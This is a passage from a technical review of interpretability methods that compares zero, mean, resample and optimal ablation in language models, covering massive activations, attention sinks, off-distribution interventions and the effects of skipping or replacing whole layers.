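| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean, as the study computed it | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Zeroing 1 percent of units lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

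Kryvosheieva and colleagues present the mean-ablation result as a successful replication, since ablating the selected units still did more harm than ablating random ones. Compared with zero ablation, the drop for selected units hardly changed, but the drop for random units more than tripled, so the difference between the two shrank by about two thirds. Taken at face value, this would suggest that most of the apparent specificity came from using zeros.

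That reading is unreliable because of how they computed the mean. According to their appendix, they averaged the activations of all units in all layers, at the last tokens of the grammatical sentences, and wrote this single number into every unit they ablated. They said they wanted to give each unit its typical value on grammatical sentences, but that would require a separate mean for each unit. Suppose one unit averages 3 on these sentences and another averages −3. Ordinary mean ablation sets the first to 3 and the second to −3. The pooled mean of the two is 0, so pooled mean ablation sets both to 0, as zero ablation does.

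In the study's Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops under zero ablation and pooled-mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. This isn't strong evidence that the results don't depend on the replacement value, because the pooled mean in these models was about 0.0001 or less in size, so both methods were in effect zero ablation. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where the pooled mean was often clearly different from zero. In those two models, replacing a unit's activation with the pooled mean may set it to a value unrelated to its usual one.

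The pooled mean probably also explains the change in the control. In the five models where it was close to zero, ablating random units should have done about the same harm under both methods, apart from differences between random draws. Almost all of the 4.14-point rise in the seven-model average would then come from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, whose drops would have to grow by about 29 points combined. Setting 1 percent of the coordinates to a common non-zero value would then harm these two models whichever coordinates were chosen. The experiment therefore does not show whether the selected units would stand out from random ones if each unit received its own mean.

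### Keeping a few parts and replacing the rest

The replacement value matters much more when a test keeps only selected units and replaces the rest than when it replaces only the selected units. Oskin used an attribution method to find the units responsible for each prediction of a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, then ran both tests on those units with the same three replacements.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
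|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the selected units: share of predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Overwrite everything else: share of predictions that survive | 33% | 5% | 3% |

When Oskin removed the selected units, changing the replacement value shifted the results by at most seven percentage points. When only those units remained, a prediction was about eleven times as likely to survive under zeros as under resampling. Part of the reason is that the removal test replaces a small fraction of the model's 46,080 units, while the keep-only test replaces nearly all of them, so any side effects of the replacement have far more chances to accumulate.

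Some units raise the logit of the predicted token and others lower it, and most of these contributions cancel. In this model the negative contributions add up to about 20 times the net contribution in the token's favour, and the median across 18 models is 7 times. Zeroing everything outside the selected set removes the negative contributions there as well as the positive ones. The correct token's logit can therefore be higher than in the intact model, which makes the selected set look more capable than it is.

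Suppose, for simplicity, that ablating some units doesn't change what the remaining units compute. The selected units add 6 to the correct token's margin over its closest competitor, and all the other units together subtract 4, so the intact margin is 2. If a researcher zeroes the other units, the margin rises to 6 and the model still predicts the correct token. If the researcher instead replaces their values with ones resampled from a prompt with a different answer, those units may still lower the margin. If they subtract 7, the margin is −1 and the prediction changes.

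Suppose the researcher removes the selected units instead. With zeros in their place, the margin is −4, and a mean or resampled value would have to add more than 4 by chance to restore the original prediction. The removal test is less sensitive to the replacement value because the large contribution disappears whatever takes its place.

A small set of units can also produce a prediction when the units outside it are replaced with something other than zeros. Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives. In a further experiment, the units outside the set contributed this predictable portion instead of zeros. The predictable portion alone gave the right token in a quarter of cases, which Oskin excluded. In the rest, a search for a sufficient set returned a median of 18 units, compared with 16 under zeros.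 The search ran separately for each kind of replacement, so it could choose units that suited that replacement. The existence of some small sufficient set therefore looks fairly robust, although the score of one fixed set can collapse when the replacement changes.

Keeping only the heads for a task and zeroing the rest of the model doesn't guarantee good performance. Bair and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when they kept those heads and knocked out most of the others. The heads were necessary for the task but far from sufficient.

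### Earlier evidence from circuit tests

Miller and colleagues had already shown in 2024 how fragile keep-only scores can be. They retested circuits that other researchers had published for small language models. For the IOI circuit, the usual score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

recovered = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit kept) / (logit difference of the intact model)

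The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A score of 100 percent means that the circuit alone produces the same logit difference as the whole model. The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported 87 percent, using mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names.

Miller and colleagues found that replacing the mean with activations from a single such prompt lowered the score. Other choices also mattered. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well over 100 percent. Scores also changed when the ablation took token positions into account, with parts outside the circuit ablated at every position and circuit heads ablated only at positions where the circuit did not include them. This method is stricter about where the circuit may act than one that ignores positions. Even with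 a fixed method, results varied widely between prompts, so an average close to 100 percent could combine prompts on which the circuit scored well above 100 percent with others on which it failed.

The clearest example involves a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the entire model left accuracy at roughly 33 percent, the same as guessing. Replacing the activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced accuracy to 0 percent, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer every time. Accuracy was also 0 percent when the circuit was kept and the rest of the model was replaced this way. Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not every part the task requires. But it does show that a circuit can score 0 even if it carries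 some of the right information, because the replacement values can outweigh its contribution.

### The case for switching a part off

Despite these problems, zero ablation has a reasonable defence. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used it to study attention heads that become active when further training teaches a model to reason at length. They wanted to know how benchmark performance changes when a group of heads is completely off. They split a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input:

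a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation leaves μ in place, so it cannot show what the model would lose without μ. Someone who plans to prune a head (delete it permanently) needs to know the effect of losing both terms, because the pruned model will run without either.

Park and colleagues also objected to mean ablation on practical grounds. A good reference mean comes from inputs with similar structure and matching token positions. IOI prompts have these properties, but long solutions to maths problems differ in length, content and the stage of reasoning reached at a given position. In a pilot experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they compared five heads that had become active through reasoning training with five that had been active only in the original model. Mean ablation of either group lowered the score on American Mathematics Competitions (AMC)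 problems from about 60 to about 50. They concluded that the method was too weak to separate the groups and chose zero ablation for their main experiments.

Failing to find a difference between the two groups of heads is a poor reason to reject a method, because the groups may be equally important for this benchmark. A harsher intervention is likely to produce larger differences, but spoofing may cause them. The main results with zeros don't consistently show that one group matters more. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the model's score from 26.6 to 16.6, while zeroing the original model's heads lowered it only to 23.3. On the AMC problems, zeroing the original model's heads lowered the score more, from 66.2 to 53.0, compared with 59.0 for the reasoning heads. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing either group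 raised the score on the 2024 examination from 40.0 to 53.3.

Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when the alternative is removing them completely, not as an accurate measure of what the heads do in a normal run.

### When the methods should agree

The split into μ and δ(x) also shows when different replacements should give the same answer. Suppose the output depends linearly on a part's activation, through a matrix W that is the same for every input, and the loss is the squared change in the output. Let D be the expected value of |Wδ(x)|², the damage from losing the part's variation. The expected losses are then

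mean ablation: D

resample ablation: 2D

zero ablation: D + |Wμ|²

Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation, as it did in the earlier worked example when later layers used s. This factor is the same for every part, so the two methods always rank parts in the same order. Zero ablation gives nearly the same result as mean ablation when |Wμ|² is small compared with D, which happens when the part's average output is close to zero or has little effect on later layers. This average has to be calculated for each part separately, over the inputs in the test, because an average pooled over many units can be zero even when most of their individual averages are not.

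Under these assumptions, mean and optimal ablation would do equal damage. In GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did only a third as much damage as mean ablation, so the assumptions fail in that model, at least for the IOI task with KL divergence as the loss. When later computation is strongly nonlinear, the formulas give no guarantee even if μ is zero.

Different replacement values are still likely to give similar results when a researcher overwrites only a few parts of the model and the model depends heavily on how those parts' outputs vary with the input. Losing that information then matters more than the side effects of the replacement, as seems to have happened with the arithmetic heads and in the test that removed Oskin's selected units. Similar results are even more likely with a coarse measure such as accuracy.

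A small effect is easier to interpret than a large one. If zero, mean or resample ablation barely changes the model's output, ablation with the optimal constant must also barely change it, so the model can perform that task without information from the ablated component. A large effect doesn't show that the model needs that information, because another constant may do far less damage.

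## How do knockouts push a model outside its normal range of activity, and when does that mislead?

Training adjusts each part of a transformer to the activations that earlier parts produce on real text. An ablation can create off-distribution activations, which no text would produce and which training has not prepared the later layers to handle. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider the possibility of such activations a fundamental problem with ablation. Activations can be off-distribution because a single value is abnormal or because individually normal values occur in an abnormal combination.

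Either kind can add spoofing to the damage, and a collapse in accuracy doesn't show how much of the damage came from lost information.

### A missing constant

Zero ablation can remove a constant that later layers rely on. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to a coordinate of the residual stream on every input, a second part adds either 0 or 3, and a neuron in a later layer outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 12. The neuron normally outputs 0 or 1, depending on the second part. If a researcher zeroes the first part, the total is 0 or 3 and the neuron always outputs 0, even though the second part is unchanged. The first part carries no information about the input, since it always adds 10, but zeroing it makes it appear to carry the second part's information. Mean ablation would replace the 10 with its average, which is also 10, so the neuron's output would not change.

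*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same risk in real models. Zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task can push relevant parts in later layers off-distribution. The paper's experiments cut a model down to the heads and MLPs that one task needs, and maintaining good performance required keeping more parts with zero ablation than with mean ablation. A list of "necessary" parts from zero ablation may therefore include some that only supply a constant.

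### Normalisation rescales what remains

Removing one contribution to the stream also rescales the others, because it changes the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, and one part contributes (6, 0) while another contributes (0, 2). The total is (6, 2), with a root mean square of

√((6² + 2²) / 2) = 4.47

so the 2 enters the next part as 2 / 4.47 = 0.45. If a researcher zeroes the first contribution, the root mean square falls to √(2² / 2) = 1.41, and the 2 enters the next part as 1.41. It is now more than three times as large, although the second contribution did not change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this a zero-sum dynamic, in which shrinking one contribution amplifies all the others.

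Other replacements can have the same effect. Suppose the first part contributes (6, 0) on half of all inputs and (−6, 0) on the other half. Resampling leaves the divisor at 4.47 whichever value it draws. The mean is (0, 0), so mean ablation amplifies the second contribution just as much as zero ablation does. More generally, an average of vectors is shorter than the vectors typically are:

|E[A]|² = E[|A|²] − (total variance of A)

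A part whose output varies a lot therefore has a mean much shorter than its usual output.

Rushing and Nanda measured this in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They ablated one head in its last layer over a million tokens of text and examined the 2 percent of tokens where the head most strongly raised the correct token's logit. The final normalisation divided by a smaller number than it had before the ablation on 91 percent of these tokens with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zeros. Dividing by a smaller number amplifies the remaining activations, which can hide part of the damage and is therefore one source of self-repair.

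To isolate the effect of rescaling, a researcher can record the divisors from the intact run and reuse them in the ablated run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used this check in GPT-2 small, where certain later heads matter more once earlier ones are gone. With fixed divisors, those heads kept about 81 percent of their increase in importance, so rescaling did not create the effect. But freezing the divisors can itself produce abnormal activations. Without its learned scale factors, RMSNorm normally produces vectors of one fixed length, which is 1.41 for two coordinates. In the example above, the frozen divisor of 4.47 would turn (0, 2) into (0, 0.45), whose length of 0.45 never occurs at that point in a normal run.

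### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few numbers in the residual stream are constant and also dominate the divisor used in normalization. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values above 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size is about 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream of a short text are this large. They always appear in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

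The researchers set these huge values to zero after layer 2, where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the values to their means instead changed accuracy by at most 0.01 points. The model therefore depends heavily on these values, but they carry almost no information about the input.

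*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of them.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
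| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing massive activations destroys some models and barely affects others, and Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly predicts which. For mean ablation, they computed one mean for the first token and another for later tokens, because the sizes differ greatly. A value of 2,557 at one position in a text of 4,096 tokens adds only 0.62 to an average over all positions, so replacing the massive activation with that average would be close to zeroing it. Outlier coordinates like these are also part of the dispute over whether language models contain a distinct set of units for language.

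*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the extreme values arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In Llama 2 7B, this turns the first token's stream towards a direction that the MLP of layer 2 amplifies enormously. The extreme values then stay in the stream until the MLP of layer 31 cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. Zeroing the layer 2 MLP would remove the extreme values from nearly the whole model, while zeroing the layer 31 MLP would let them reach the last layer, which doesn't normally receive them.

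Massive activations also shape attention. At the first token, they make the normalisation divisor so large that the token's other activations shrink almost to nothing, so the vector that reaches the heads is nearly the same in every prompt. Many heads give most of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, the sink takes up weight that would otherwise go to meaningful tokens.

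*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first layer's MLP output at the start token in LLaMA3 8B prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth. Someone who zeroed this output while studying grammar would probably see grammar fail, but most other abilities would probably fail too, because heads throughout the model would be attending to the wrong places.

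Zero is sometimes less disruptive than a random value. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single coordinate in LLaMA-3.2-1B that controls the massive activations. Researchers varied its value at the first token, just before the MLP that produces these activations. At −2.5 and above, a range that includes zero, the first token received 89 percent of attention in the next layer. At −7.5 and below, it received about 46 percent. Zeroing this coordinate would therefore leave the attention sink at the first token intact, while a random value from a wide enough distribution would sometimes weaken it.

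These results show how much a trained model depends on its sinks, not that every transformer needs them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with small changes to the architecture. An extra normalisation step after each part cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity. A gate on attention almost eliminated the sinks with little loss of performance. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the sinks completely from existing models lowers performance, but moderate weakening improves it.

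### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Miller and colleagues favour mean and resample ablation partly because these methods keep activations closer to their usual distribution. But a resampled value can fall within its normal range and still be inconsistent with the activations the researcher left unchanged.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and its normal values fill a disc of radius r. One input puts the activation at the right-hand edge of the disc, at a distance r from the centre, and another puts it at the top edge. Now take the first coordinate from the first input and the second coordinate from the other. The new point lies r to the right of the centre and r above it, at a distance of

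√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r

Each coordinate has a value that the model does produce, but the point lies well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to every other shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, which is the only shape where the permitted range of one coordinate does not depend on the other. With any other shape, swapping coordinates between enough pairs of inputs is certain to produce an abnormal state.

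The proof covers resample ablation directly, but mean ablation behaves differently. If a researcher sets a point's first coordinate to its value at the centre of the disc and keeps the second, the point stays in the disc. If normal activations lie only on the rim, though, mean ablation moves most of them into the empty interior. Whether resample or mean ablation keeps activations closer to normal depends on the shape of the distribution, which researchers rarely know.

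In a language model, such a contradiction can involve conflicting facts. If a researcher replaces one head's output with its output on a prompt about a basketball player, while other parts of the model still carry information about baseball, the later layers receive evidence for both sports.

### Noise compared with a different prompt

Changing the prompt instead of an activation avoids these contradictions, because the model then computes every activation from the same text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this approach with adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key tokens, as causal tracing does. To change the prompt, they replaced those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". After either change, they restored the original activation of one part of the model, or those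 of a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far this recovered the original answer.

Noise and token replacement identified different locations as important. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance for factual recall in the MLPs around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with token replacement, which hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper results.

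Attention patterns in GPT-2 small suggest why token replacement and noise give different results. In the IOI task, certain heads near the end of the model find the correct name and copy it. On intact prompts, they gave that name 58 percent of their attention. With token replacement, the pattern survived, but the two names swapped roles. With noise, the heads gave 26 percent of their attention to one name and 21 percent to the other. The noise removed the information about which name was correct and also disrupted how the heads normally select one.

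Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They also added the noise at the model's input, so they did not test overwriting a later layer with noise. Still, if noise at the input disrupts heads near the end of the model, noise written into a middle layer could plausibly do the same.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An abnormal state doesn't necessarily invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the normal distribution harmless if later computation ignores it. Suppose the next operation multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and an intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

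W(h + v) = Wh

and the result is the same however unusual h + v may be.

A departure is pernicious, in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after the intervention. They built a small network to show how this can happen. It has four inputs and assigns an example to class A if the sum of three neurons is positive. One of these neurons computes

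max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 on every normal input. The researchers then added to each class B example the average difference between the two classes, a common way to test whether a direction represents a class. Both class B examples changed to class A, as a researcher would hope. For one of them, however, the whole positive score came from the neuron that is always silent on normal inputs. The intervention gave the expected answer through a mechanism that the network never uses.

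Knocking out a coordinate in the same network could also activate this neuron, although Grant and colleagues did not try it. The third input, h₃, is 1 on every normal example, so it carries no information. For the class A example (1, 0, 1, 0), the network's score is 0.25. Zeroing h₃ raises the silent neuron's activation from 0 to 1 and the score to 1.25. Mean ablation leaves h₃ at 1 and changes nothing. The fivefold rise under zeroing would suggest that h₃ has an important role, perhaps in suppressing class A, even though it never varies in normal runs.

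An intervention can also appear harmless in one context and change the output in another. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A when a separate context value is low and an unrelated third class when it is higher. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice. Grant and colleagues add that an effect through a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

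### Planted pathways in real language models

In an ordinary model nobody knows which interventions work through a hidden pathway, so nobody can check a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each planted unit's threshold slightly above the highest input it received on any test prompt, so the units stayed inactive on all those prompts and left the model's behaviour unchanged.

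The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and "he" or "she" to match a person. The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions, each intended to make the model give the answer to a paired prompt. They compared the results with the pathways switched on and off. An intervention that gave the intended answer only with the pathways on had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen then tested whether various scores could identify these false successes. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. One natural score is the distance from the altered activation to the nearest normal one. Its AUROC ranged from 0.20 to 0.62 across models and tasks. On the he/she task it was below 0.5 in every model, meaning that false successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than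 genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a planted pathway lets a small change tip the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

Their own test examines later layers instead. It reruns the intervention while clamping each later MLP neuron to the range it covers in normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models on a harder version, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Moving the later activations closer to common normal patterns before clamping helped in most cases, but not all.

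Interventions found by optimisation were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which direction in an activation to swap between two prompts. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the he/she task in models with the more visible pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways.

Pathways planted by a researcher show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The result was more worrying in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30 percent of its remaining successes on the is/are task looked suspicious. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about out-of-range neurons.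 In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 percent of false successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6 percent of those that involved abnormal combinations.

### What carries over to knockouts

Two studies, one by Grant and colleagues and one by Liu and Chen, tested patching and learned subspace swaps, not knockouts. The circle proof covers resample ablation, but the rates measured in these studies do not apply to knockouts. A swap usually takes its new value from a closely matched prompt, whereas zeroing a whole layer at every position disturbs the model much more.

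Knockouts are probably more likely than swaps to produce false positives. A knockout counts as a finding if performance falls, which almost any disruption can cause, whereas a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular answer, which most disruptions won't do. The results with planted pathways also suggest that the computation after a knockout can be abnormal even when the replacement value is close to normal activations.

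Optimal ablation needs particular care because it also relies on gradient descent. Unlike a swap, a constant cannot fake an answer that depends on the input, but it could lower the average damage by activating normally inactive units. The model would then manage without the part's information, but not by working as it usually does.

Swaps and knockouts can also disagree when nothing is off-distribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised network. Suppose two parts each contribute −0.5 to a margin of −1, whose sign decides the answer. Knocking out either part alone leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same even though both parts contribute equally to it. Swapping either part's −0.5 for +1 from another prompt gives +0.5, which changes the answer.

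A knockout can help test whether a swap has found a mechanism the model really uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a swap that appeared to control whether Llama-3.1-8B carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. The swap made the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. Knocking out the two dimensions that the swap used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1. They concluded that the swap had joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes problems with a carry and another that shifts the answer by ten. Later layers may have compensated for the knockout, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. Sutter and colleagues also point out that such a swap can put the model in a state that it reaches on other inputs. Staying on-distribution therefore doesn't guarantee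 that an intervention has found the model's real mechanism.

### When zero is a normal value

Zero ablation is least objectionable for neurons that usually output 0. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0 whenever its input is negative. Suppose one outputs 0 on 99 percent of inputs and 5 on the rest. Zeroing it sets it to its most common value, while mean ablation sets it to 0.05, a value it never produces. On the inputs where the neuron would have output 5, zeroing can still create an abnormal combination of activations, because other neurons that normally fire with it remain active.

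Zero can also be an ordinary value for units whose activation is never exactly zero. As a control for zeroing massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary ones, some close to the median size, and performance did not drop. In LLaMA2-7B, the typical value at such a position was 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero was well within the normal range. Changing four of many thousands of numbers is a mild test, but it shows that zeros as such don't break the model.

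Training with dropout also makes zeros less unusual for a model, but removing a larger part may still be unusual. If dropout zeroes each number independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance that it zeroes all 64 numbers in one head's output is 10⁻⁶⁴, so training covers scattered zeros but not a missing head. Some training methods drop whole layers at random, so the remaining layers adapt to a layer's absence. Skipping one layer is then fairly normal for the model, unlike skipping many more layers than training ever dropped at once.

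However, a model that has adapted to missing parts may also have learned substitutes for them, as in the three-module example from the causal scrubbing appendix. If so, a small drop in performance after zeroing a part doesn't show that the part normally does nothing.

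## What happens when a whole layer is removed?

Zero ablation of a whole layer is equivalent to skipping it. Researchers often skip each layer in turn and plot the damage against the layer's position, which gives a depth profile. The choice of measure, the model's training and the layer's position itself all affect the curve, so a peak does not by itself show where the model performs the tested task.

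### One layer at a time

Early results showed that language models tolerate the removal of most single layers. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Belrose and colleagues reported that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity. They noted that Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer exceptionally important in residual image classifiers.

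Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared their predictions with the intact models' on a million tokens of text. Models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their top predictions. That range must exclude the first layer, because removing it was catastrophic in every model. Without it, the models spread their probabilities thinly over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. A 2025 revision of the paper found the first layer just as critical in newer models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2.

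In Lad and colleagues' view, the first layer extends the embedding table by converting raw token vectors into the form that later layers learned to use. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike what it saw in training. The last layer was also sensitive, but this varied more between models. Swapping it with the layer before it ruined the predictions of some models, while GPT-2 models kept most of theirs.

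In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. On LAMBADA, a test of word prediction, performance collapsed when they skipped an early layer, but skipping a middle layer did little harm. Some of the damage from skipping early layers may come from losing massive activations, which arise in this model's second layer.

More recent work has looked at what a skip does inside the model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed ten GSM8K problems, and recorded how much each later layer's contribution to the stream changed:

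change in layer l = |u_l − ū_l| / |u_l|

Here u_l is what layer l adds in the intact run (a_l + m_l in the earlier notation), and ū_l is what it adds after the skip. The comparison uses the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a model might need some layers only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as much.

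They then skipped a layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect only after that position. Most layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, apart from a few at the very top. A related test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced the whole stream at one token with an average stream. This affected the answer when done in the first half of the model but had minimal effect in the second half. Late layers therefore seem mainly to refine the prediction at the current position, and later positions make little use of their results. A researcher who measures only future tokens would conclude that these layers hardly matter and miss their effect on the current prediction.

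### Replacing a layer's contribution instead of skipping it

Skipping a layer leaves later layers with too little information, while other interventions give them incorrect information, or correct information computed in the wrong order. In Lad and colleagues' experiments, swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Both swapped layers still contributed, although each worked from an input it would not normally receive.

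Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared several treatments of a whole band of middle layers in Llama 2 7B, without any retraining. They scored each variant on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model, and took the median over several benchmarks. From most to least harmful, the treatments were:

1. Replacing every layer in the band with a copy of the central layer
2. Skipping the band
3. Running all its layers in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
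4. Running the layers in reverse order
5. Running them in random order
6. Running them in parallel three times, feeding the average back in each time

Replacing layers with copies of the central layer quickly reduced performance to guessing, so the wrong contribution can be worse than none. To find out why, Sun and colleagues compared the streams after skipping a band of five layers with the streams after replacing the band with five copies of the central layer. After the skip, the streams at different depths resembled one another much as they did in the intact model. With the copies, they became less similar, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

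A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose five layers each add a vector of length 1 to the stream, the five vectors are at right angles to one another, and the central layer adds the same vector every time it runs. Along these five directions, the intact model adds (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) in total.

| Replacement | What the band adds | Distance from the intact stream |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | √5 = 2.24 |
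| Five random vectors of length 1, at right angles to these and to each other | Nothing in these directions, length √5 elsewhere | √10 = 3.16 |
| Five copies of the central layer | (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) | √20 = 4.47 |

Copying the central layer puts the stream twice as far from its normal value as skipping does, assuming the layers' contributions are all at right angles. In real models they are not, and distance is only a rough guide to damage. For example, skipping does more harm than resampling if a layer mainly adds a large constant that later layers need.

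Repeating layers isn't always harmful. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, without removing any layers. In the second half of the models this made predictions more confident, and at 80 to 90 percent of the depth it also improved benchmark scores. The copies in Sun, Pickett and colleagues' experiment did more harm partly because they replaced other layers.

### Resetting a layer's weights

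Another way to put wrong content into a layer is to change its weights. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did this to image classifiers, one layer at a time and without further training. They either reset the layer's weights to their random values from before training (re-initialisation) or drew new random values (re-randomisation).

Replacing a layer's weights with random ones differs from ablation as defined so far. The replacement is partial in Li and Janson's sense, because the layer still computes its output from the current input. The layer also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, whereas noise drawn afresh for each run varies.

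In a small network with three hidden layers and no residual stream, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to guessing. Restoring a layer's initial weights caused a severe loss of accuracy only in the first layer. The researchers suggest that the other layers can work as random projections, which scramble their input without destroying the information in it. Later layers would have trained with one particular projection, which may explain why restoring it does little harm but substituting a new one makes the network fail.

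Residual networks behaved differently. Many blocks tolerated new random weights as well as their initial ones, probably because the stream that bypasses a block carries much more than the block adds. The most sensitive blocks included the first block of each stage, where the image representation changes size and the stream cannot pass through unchanged. In a 152-layer network, restoring the initial weights of one of the other blocks raised the error rate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 31.7 to 32.4 percent on average. In a 50-layer network, the average increase was from 34.7 to 38.5 percent.

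A layer's importance also depends partly on how much of the network's capacity the task requires. Some blocks that a smaller residual network could do without on CIFAR10, an easier image dataset, became critical on ImageNet.

### Profiles change with the measure

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models in different ways on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Likelihood scoring tests whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. Generation scoring requires the model to write out an answer.

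Removing the earliest layers caused nearly all the loss in performance under likelihood scoring, but under generation scoring, removing middle and deep layers also lowered performance substantially. The questions, models and ablations were the same, so the difference must come from the scoring.

One likely reason is that small errors accumulate when a model writes. Suppose that skipping a layer changes 5 percent of top predictions, the mildest result in Lad and colleagues' range, and that each token is equally likely to change. The chance that a 100-token answer contains no changed token is

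0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

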